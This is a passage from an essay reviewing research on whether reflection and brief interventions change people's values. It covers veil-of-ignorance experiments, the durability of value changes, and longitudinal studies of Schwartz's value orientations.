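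This counts against the idea that arguments alone do much to widen people's concern. But the voters did have to think, because they had to compare a stranger's experience with their own. A man who hated being mocked for his accent might realise that he shouldn't mock other people for being different. He would be applying a value he already had to people he used to leave out. If he comes to care about those people for their own sake, one of his values has widened, though the surveys don't show how often that happened.

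It is also uncertain whether this counts as reflective revision. The voters didn't set out to change, and the canvassers chose the topic and the direction. Nobody seems to have asked the voters later whether they were glad they had changed. But someone who wanted to become less prejudiced could arrange such conversations, much as Hanson recommends spending time with people whose values differ from one's own.

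### Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance

Philosophers have long suggested another way to correct for favouritism: asking what you would want if you didn't know which of the people involved you would be. Rawls called this reasoning behind a veil of ignorance. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested its effects in seven experiments with 6,261 participants, reported in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019).

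In the trolley case, for example, participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people at risk. They would have a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if someone pushed the one man, and a 1 in 6 chance otherwise. When they then judged the ordinary version of the case, they were more likely to approve of sacrificing the one man than people who hadn't done the exercise. In another experiment, the exercise made people more likely to choose the more effective of two charities for a real donation.

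Huang, Greene, Bazerman and two colleagues later used the exercise to ask who should get a hospital's last ventilator during the Covid pandemic. People who did the exercise were more willing to give the ventilator to a younger patient, even if they were old themselves.

The exercise makes people think impartially for a few minutes. Most of them presumably valued impartiality already, so it seems to change how they apply that value. It also favors some values over others. A woman who thinks it wrong to use a man as a tool could accept that she would take the better odds behind the veil, and still deny that this settles whether anyone may push him. If she changes her answer, an experiment that ends the same afternoon can't show whether she corrected a bias or briefly forgot her objection.

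### How long the changes last

Most of the 25 experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed were on university students. Most measured people's values before and after the task, but only two had a delayed test, one after four weeks and the other after three months. In the four-week experiment, Sharon Arieli and colleagues spent half an hour trying to make students care more about others. The students read evidence that most people are kinder than is generally believed, recalled a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. Their concern for others was still about 0.4 standard deviations higher four weeks later.

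Even that result may depend on circumstances. Researchers used similar tasks with 140 people during the pandemic and found no increase in concern for others, though the participants came to care more about tradition, conformity and security. The researchers suggest that following rules and keeping one's distance were ways of looking after people at the time.

Bardi and Goodwin, whose theory guided several of these experiments, distinguish between an automatic route to value change and one that takes conscious thought. They expect a single reminder of a value to have a temporary effect unless people are reminded repeatedly or start to think about the value deliberately. One session might then matter mainly because of what it leads to. A student who joins the NAACP after Rokeach's experiment will meet people who talk about equality every month, and they could sustain her commitment long after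 she has forgotten the tables.

In one of the longest follow-ups, Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante arranged for some students at a Los Angeles college to hear a 50-minute talk about how meat affects the climate and their health. For the next three years, meat's share of those students' meals was 5.6 percentage points lower, with no sign that the effect was fading. But the talk gave them new information about consequences, and they may have cared about the climate and their health just as much before, so even a change that lasts for years can be superficial.

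Newer research still doesn't show whether reflection changes values. *The well-being and ill-being impacts of values clarification* (Napier and Mangat, 2026) reviews randomised trials in which people chose their most important values and reflected on them. These trials measured whether people felt better afterwards, which provides little evidence about whether they came to value anything new.

Ordinary life seems to change adults' values slowly too. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz’s Value Orientations* covers 25 groups of adults and reports that people mostly kept their positions relative to one another, even through events that might have changed their values. If emigrating or becoming a parent usually changes a person's ratings only a little, an hour of reflection would probably change them less. Rokeach's results after more than a year are therefore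 surprising, and worth testing again on people who didn't grow up during the civil rights movement.

Experiments can't easily reproduce the changes that matter most to Callard, in which someone spends years learning to appreciate music or children and chooses to keep going, because researchers can't randomly assign people to twenty years of reflection. A small average effect could also hide the one student in a hundred whose life began to change with a single class. To detect such cases, researchers would have to ask the same people over decades how highly they rate equality and what their other values now depend on.
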